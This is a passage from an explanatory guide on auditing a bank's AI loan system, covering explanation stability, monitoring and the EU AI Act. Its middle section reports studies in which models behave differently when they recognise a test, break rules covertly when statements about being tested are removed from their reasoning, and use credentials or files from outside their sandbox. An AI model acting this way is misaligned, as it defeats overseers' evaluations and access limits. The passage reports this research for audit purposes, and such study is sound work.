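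Once the auditor detects a shift, she can recalibrate. Correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points 95% of the time. The correction helped much less with individual pupils' results. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. After recalibration it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. A correction also may not work in another place, since five of 11 models differed markedly in strictness between the Brazilian essays and a set of American ones.

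### From a test to real use

A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use. Real requests may be harder or messier, and a model may react to signs that someone is testing it. The auditor can separate these effects by replaying real requests in the test setup.

Suppose the bank's chatbot warns customers about fees in 95% of prepared test conversations but only 80% of real ones. Replaying the real requests with the same model, prompts and tools produces the warning 83% of the time. Differences between the prepared and real requests therefore account for 12 points of the 15-point gap, and the setting accounts for at most three. Replays can still look artificial, for example if a simulated tool returns a balance that doesn't match the customer's file.

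Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a related comparison by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases, compared with 5–24% of the real ones.

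The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the goal as respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when it assumed the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning. The guesses may not account for the whole difference, because the groups were not assigned at random and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

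A model that recognises a test may also behave better. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Removing statements about being tested from the models' reasoning led to more covert rule-breaking, and adding such statements led to less. This is stronger evidence of cause than comparing cases in which models happened to mention the test. Given both studies, an auditor can't assume a test result is too favourable or too harsh just because the model noticed the test.

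In some tests, models now very often recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The 96% figure shows that the model almost always considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show whether this changed the model's behavior, for better or worse, or how often the model considers the same possibility in real use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, the test would resemble real use more closely than the 96% suggests.

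Such a high rate also leaves few runs for comparison. In 500 runs, only 20 would show no sign of suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Those 20 runs might also involve unusually simple tasks.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its isolated test system in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The new model also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement may be real, but these two results alone can't show how much of it would carry over to ordinary work.

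It would be more useful to measure how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic reports evidence from inside the model linking recognition of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. But cheema argues that Anthropic doesn't estimate the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. An auditor could estimate both by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look.

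### Monitoring after release

No test before release covers every later customer, version or task, so the bank has to keep checking. For each decision it should log:

- the file and everything else the system received, including retrieved documents;
- the model version, system prompt, tools and settings;
- the decision and the stated reason;
- the explanation software's version, seed and comparison group;
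- whether a loan officer overruled the decision, and later whether the customer repaid.

For an AI agent, the log should also include every action taken, because written reasoning may become less useful for oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI article, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

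The auditor should regularly run both the saved files and a fresh sample of recent applications through the system. If results change on the saved files, the system has changed. If they change only on the recent ones, the customers have probably changed. If neither changes but fewer borrowers repay than their scores predict, something the model doesn't account for has made borrowers less likely to repay.

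Monitoring accuracy alone can miss changes in a model's explanations. In *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral simulated a data stream whose patterns shifted repeatedly. Their two models separated the two classes well throughout, with scores of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the SHAP values for one class moved sharply when the data changed.

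Their index shows when such a shift happens. For each period, it forecasts a feature's typical SHAP value from earlier periods and divides the forecast error by the usual spread of the values to get *r*. The penalty for that period is *r*²/(*τ*² + *r*²), where *τ* sets how large an error must be to matter, and the index is one minus the average penalty. Suppose the bank sets *τ* to 3 and checks eight months. *r* is 1 in seven of them, giving a penalty of 0.10 each, and 6 in March, giving a penalty of 0.80. The index is 1 − 1.5/8 ≈ 0.81, and March accounts for more than half of the 0.19 shortfall from 1.

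The index doesn't identify the cause of a change. In the simulation, it was right for the explanations to change, because the data had changed. The index also calculates the usual spread from the whole series, including later periods, so a bank that wanted a live alarm would have to estimate the spread from past months only.

How often to retest depends on how many bad decisions the bank could tolerate before learning that the model has changed. If the model decides 200 applications a day, it could decide 1,400 after a change before a weekly test caught it, even if the first test did so. Daily tests would reduce this to 200, but at the usual 5% significance level they would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The auditor could require a second failed test on the same day before raising an alarm. If the two tests' errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one a year,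 but a test that catches a change 86% of the time would confirm the change that day only 74% of the time.

She should also retest before any planned change to the model, prompt, tools or explanation software. Between planned changes, she should open a review if results on the saved files change by more than the tolerance she set in advance, if a leading reason suddenly becomes more or less common, or if repayments leave the predicted range. A rise in overruled decisions is another good reason for a review, because loan officers may notice a problem that the saved files don't contain.

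## Deciding what an unstable result still supports

When a claim fails its stability test, a weaker claim is often still supported. The cause of the instability determines which one, so the auditor should find the cause before discarding or rewriting anything.

| Cause | What the auditor sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Results differ between unchanged reruns, and the average settles as runs accumulate | Run more and average |
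| An arbitrary analytic choice | Each setting gives a steady answer, but the settings disagree | Justify one standard setting, or report the range |
| A real difference between groups or sites | One analysis gives steady answers within each group and different answers between groups | Make a separate claim for each group |
| A non-unique explanation | Several explanations of the same model pass every available test | Make a coarser claim that they all share |

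She should start with noise, because it affects every later comparison. If the instability has several causes, it needs several remedies.

### What each remedy costs and how it fails

Halving the standard error of an average takes four times as many runs. If the debt contribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, averaging 100 runs gives a standard error of 0.002, and averaging 400 gives 0.001.

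Averaging is also only appropriate if the runs scatter around one answer. Suppose two servers hold different versions of the model, so time in the job lowers the applicant's score by 0.08 in half the runs and raises it by 0.08 in the other half. The average is zero, so a letter based on it would say that her time in the job made no difference, which is false for both versions. The auditor should plot the runs before averaging them. If they form two clusters, the auditor should find out what separates them and report the result for each.

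A standard setting is easy to adopt and makes reports comparable, but the bank needs a better reason than convenience for choosing it. For example, if the letter is meant to explain how the applicant differs from people who got loans, the comparison group should be those people. A standard can hide the disagreement without showing that the chosen setting is right. It may also fix the wrong setting. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the methods of replacing removed activity, combined with the altered prompts, explained 79% of the variation in circuit size. The performance measure explained less than 1% of it, yet had the largest effect on the statement a company would file.

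Reporting a range keeps the disagreement visible. The applicant can still use "debt lowered the score by 0.12 to 0.21", but she can't tell from "income changed the score by between −0.09 and +0.03" whether income raised or lowered her score. One badly chosen setting can widen a range a lot. The range is also not a confidence interval, because nobody drew the settings at random.

Making a separate claim about each group takes more data. If the auditor splits 400 files evenly among eight groups, the standard error for each group is about 2.8 times as large as for the whole set. If she also tests each group for a difference at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, she has a 34% chance of finding at least one when none exists. She should choose the groups in advance and confirm any surprising difference on new files. Even then, results from two branches don't support a claim about a third.

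A coarser claim gives the reader less to act on. If the applicant's debts and her missed payments would each have been enough for a refusal, the bank can tell her that her borrowing record was the problem, but it can't single out either one. An engineer whose feature changes from seed to seed may still be able to claim that a wider region of the model's activity recurs. But a coarser claim can also be unstable. The simplest statement that *Explanation Multiplicity* generated for a person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and 39.5% of pairs of specifications still produced different ones.

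Sometimes an unstable explanation supports no useful claim. The auditor should then report that the score is stable but that the bank has no reliable explanation for it. If the bank has to give reasons, it may need a simpler model.

### A rule for accepting a claim

The auditor also needs to decide how much disagreement is too much. Mahale proposes a rule for claims that a company files with a regulator, and calls a claim that passes "filable". The company follows four steps:

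1. It declares every specification that a competent analyst could defend, citing a source for each option.
2. It publishes a program that turns each result into a claim. The program can't be a language model, because the model's own variation would mix with the variation under study.
3. It runs all the specifications and calculates the modal share.
4. It accepts the most common claim at tolerance α if the modal share is at least 1 − α.

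The company must also report the flip rate and how many specifications produced no claim under each option. If it pools different kinds of results, such as circuits of different sizes, it must break the figures down by kind.

Suppose the bank wants to tell the applicant the main reason for her refusal. It declares five comparison groups, two attribution methods and two ways of handling correlated features, which make 20 specifications. The program reports whichever factor lowered the score most. Debt comes first in 15 specifications, income in three and time in the job in two. The modal share is 15/20 = 0.75, and the flip rate is

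1 − (15 × 14 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 1 − 218/380 = 0.43

At α = 0.20 the rule requires a modal share of 0.80, so the claim that debt was the main reason fails. It would have passed if one more specification had favoured debt. If that specification had been one of the three that favoured income, the flip rate would still have been 0.36, so a claim can pass even when more than a third of pairs of analyses disagree. At α = 0.05 the bank would need 19 of the 20 specifications to favour debt, which would give a flip rate of 0.10. Mahale tested his circuits at tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and they failed at all three.

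### Objections to the rule

The bank that wants to file the claim also chooses the specifications. Suppose four of the five specifications that don't favour debt use the same comparison group. If the bank leaves that group out, 15 of the remaining 16 specifications favour debt, and the claim passes even at α = 0.10. The bank could instead add two near-copies of a comparison group that always favours debt. Then 23 of 28 specifications, or 0.82, would favour debt, and the claim would pass at α = 0.20.

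Mahale would require the company to publish its list and cite a source for every option, so the regulator doesn't have to judge which analysis is correct. This makes manipulation easier to spot, but somebody still has to notice a missing option or a near-duplicate. It would be safer for the regulator or an independent body to set the list before anyone sees the results.

Most of the specifications can also be wrong together, for instance if both attribution methods credit features that are only correlated with the ones the model uses. So the auditor still has to change the debts in the file and rerun the model. If the score doesn't change, she should reject the claim however many specifications support it, unless another factor could have produced the same score on its own.

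Vague claims pass most easily. "The applicant's finances lowered her score" would probably hold under all 20 specifications. A perfect score can mean little, as Mahale's random circuits show. Those with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the model, so his program gave them all the same statement, for a modal share of 1. The auditor should check that the claim fails for some other applicants, as she should with any explanation that might be the same for everyone. She should also require the bank to declare its possible wordings in advance, since a bank that tries enough of them will eventually find one that passes.

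### Matching the words to the evidence

A stable claim can still be worded too strongly. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability research, sorts evidence using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are observation, intervention and the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The table applies the ladder to the engineer's "missed payments" feature.

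| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is more active on files that the model refuses | "The feature's activity predicts refusals" | "The model refuses people because of this feature" |
| Switching the feature off reduces refusals on the test files | "Switching it off lowers the refusal rate on these files" | "This is the refusal mechanism" |
| An analysis of one file establishes what the model would have done with the feature off | "With the feature off, the model would have approved this file" | "The same is true of other applicants" |

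The last kind of evidence is the hardest to get because the analyst has to specify everything that stays fixed while the feature changes. The bank can much more easily answer a similar question about an input by editing the applicant's debts and rerunning the original scoring model.

The ladder mainly limits which verb a claim can use, while a stability test limits how widely the claim applies. If different searches find different circuits that work equally well, the engineer should write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", even if her interventions on the one she found were flawless.

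Joshi and colleagues also checked how well the wording of published claims matches the evidence. Of 185 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% used language from a higher rung than the method could support. The gap was two rungs in 12.4% of claims, for example when a classifier could read a property from a model's activity and the claim was that the model "encodes" it. Such wording was as common in the rest of the papers as in their abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

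These figures describe wording and don't show that the findings were wrong. The study counted "may encode" as "encodes", and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit that a paper found. Treating such conventional phrases as harmless lowers the rate to 47%. The measurement is also unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the claims, and people checked some of its work. An automated rerun using the same model and a fixed prompt gave a rate of 41.9%. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of roughly half, but not one much more precise than that.

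### What EU law requires

Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that the EU's AI Act treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the Act covers the bank's system. An amendment to the Act, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery safety parts or medical devices, the requirements generally apply from 2 August 2028.

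From December 2027, the organisation that develops the system (the provider) must document the system for the authorities. Among the required contents, the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the system's general logic, the tests of its accuracy and robustness, and the technical measures that help the deployer interpret its outputs. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that uses a model it built is both provider and deployer. Under *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the system must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately.

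None of these provisions requires anyone to test whether explanations are stable. The closest one, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires consistent performance, but it concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A model could arguably comply if it always gave the applicant 0.35, even if its explanation software kept changing the reason.

Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no standard for how stable the explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. An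 applicant can hardly challenge a reason that changes with the comparison group, so the bank should test whether its reasons are stable, even though no article requires it.

It is unclear when this right starts to apply. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The applicant may therefore not be able to rely on Article 86 against the bank's current model. She may have a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law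 does not already provide the right, and an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may add little in practice.

Technical standards could still introduce a stability test. Digital Policy Alert reports that a standard for providers' quality management became applicable on 14 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the transparency standard as a draft whose stated scope covers requirements and guidance for transparency but doesn't mention a stability test. The draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). For now, a bank that tests its explanations has to set and defend its own tolerance for instability.

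### A model report for the loan system

The report below covers the applicant's refusal by the original scoring model. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Loan scoring model, version 3.2. This file scored 0.35 in all 50 reruns, below the cut-off of 0.50. |
| Claims declared in advance | A: Debt lowered this score more than any other factor. B: Debt was one of the two factors that lowered it most. |
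| Tolerance | α = 0.20, so at least 80% of specifications must support a claim. |
| Repeat baseline | With 100 randomly chosen background customers, debt came first in 41 of 50 runs. With 1,600, it came first in all 50. The results below use 1,600. |
| Specifications | Five comparison groups, two attribution methods and two ways of handling correlated features, making 20. All 20 produced a result. |
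| Claim A | Debt came first in 15, income in three and time in the job in two. Modal share 0.75, flip rate 0.43. Rejected. |
| Claim B | True in 19 of 20. Modal share 0.95, flip rate 0.10. Accepted. |
| Test on the model | Giving the applicant typical debts raised her score by 0.15 on average. Giving her a typical income raised it by 0.05. |
| Can claim B fail? | Yes. It was true of 58 of 100 other refused applicants at this branch. |
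| Second branch | Claim B was true of 21 of 100 refused applicants there, using the same model and comparison group. That branch needs its own statement about typical reasons. |
| Retraining | Claim B held for this applicant in 17 of 25 retrained models, so it applies only to version 3.2. |
| Wording for the letter | "Your existing debts were one of the two factors that lowered your score most." |
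| Wording to avoid | "Debt was the main reason." "Paying off your credit card would get you the loan." |
| Not tested | Whether applicants understand the letter, and whether the model correctly predicts who will repay. |
| Retest | Before any change to the model, the comparison group or the explanation software. |
| Records | Saved file, software versions, random seeds, the full list of specifications and the program that turns results into claims. |
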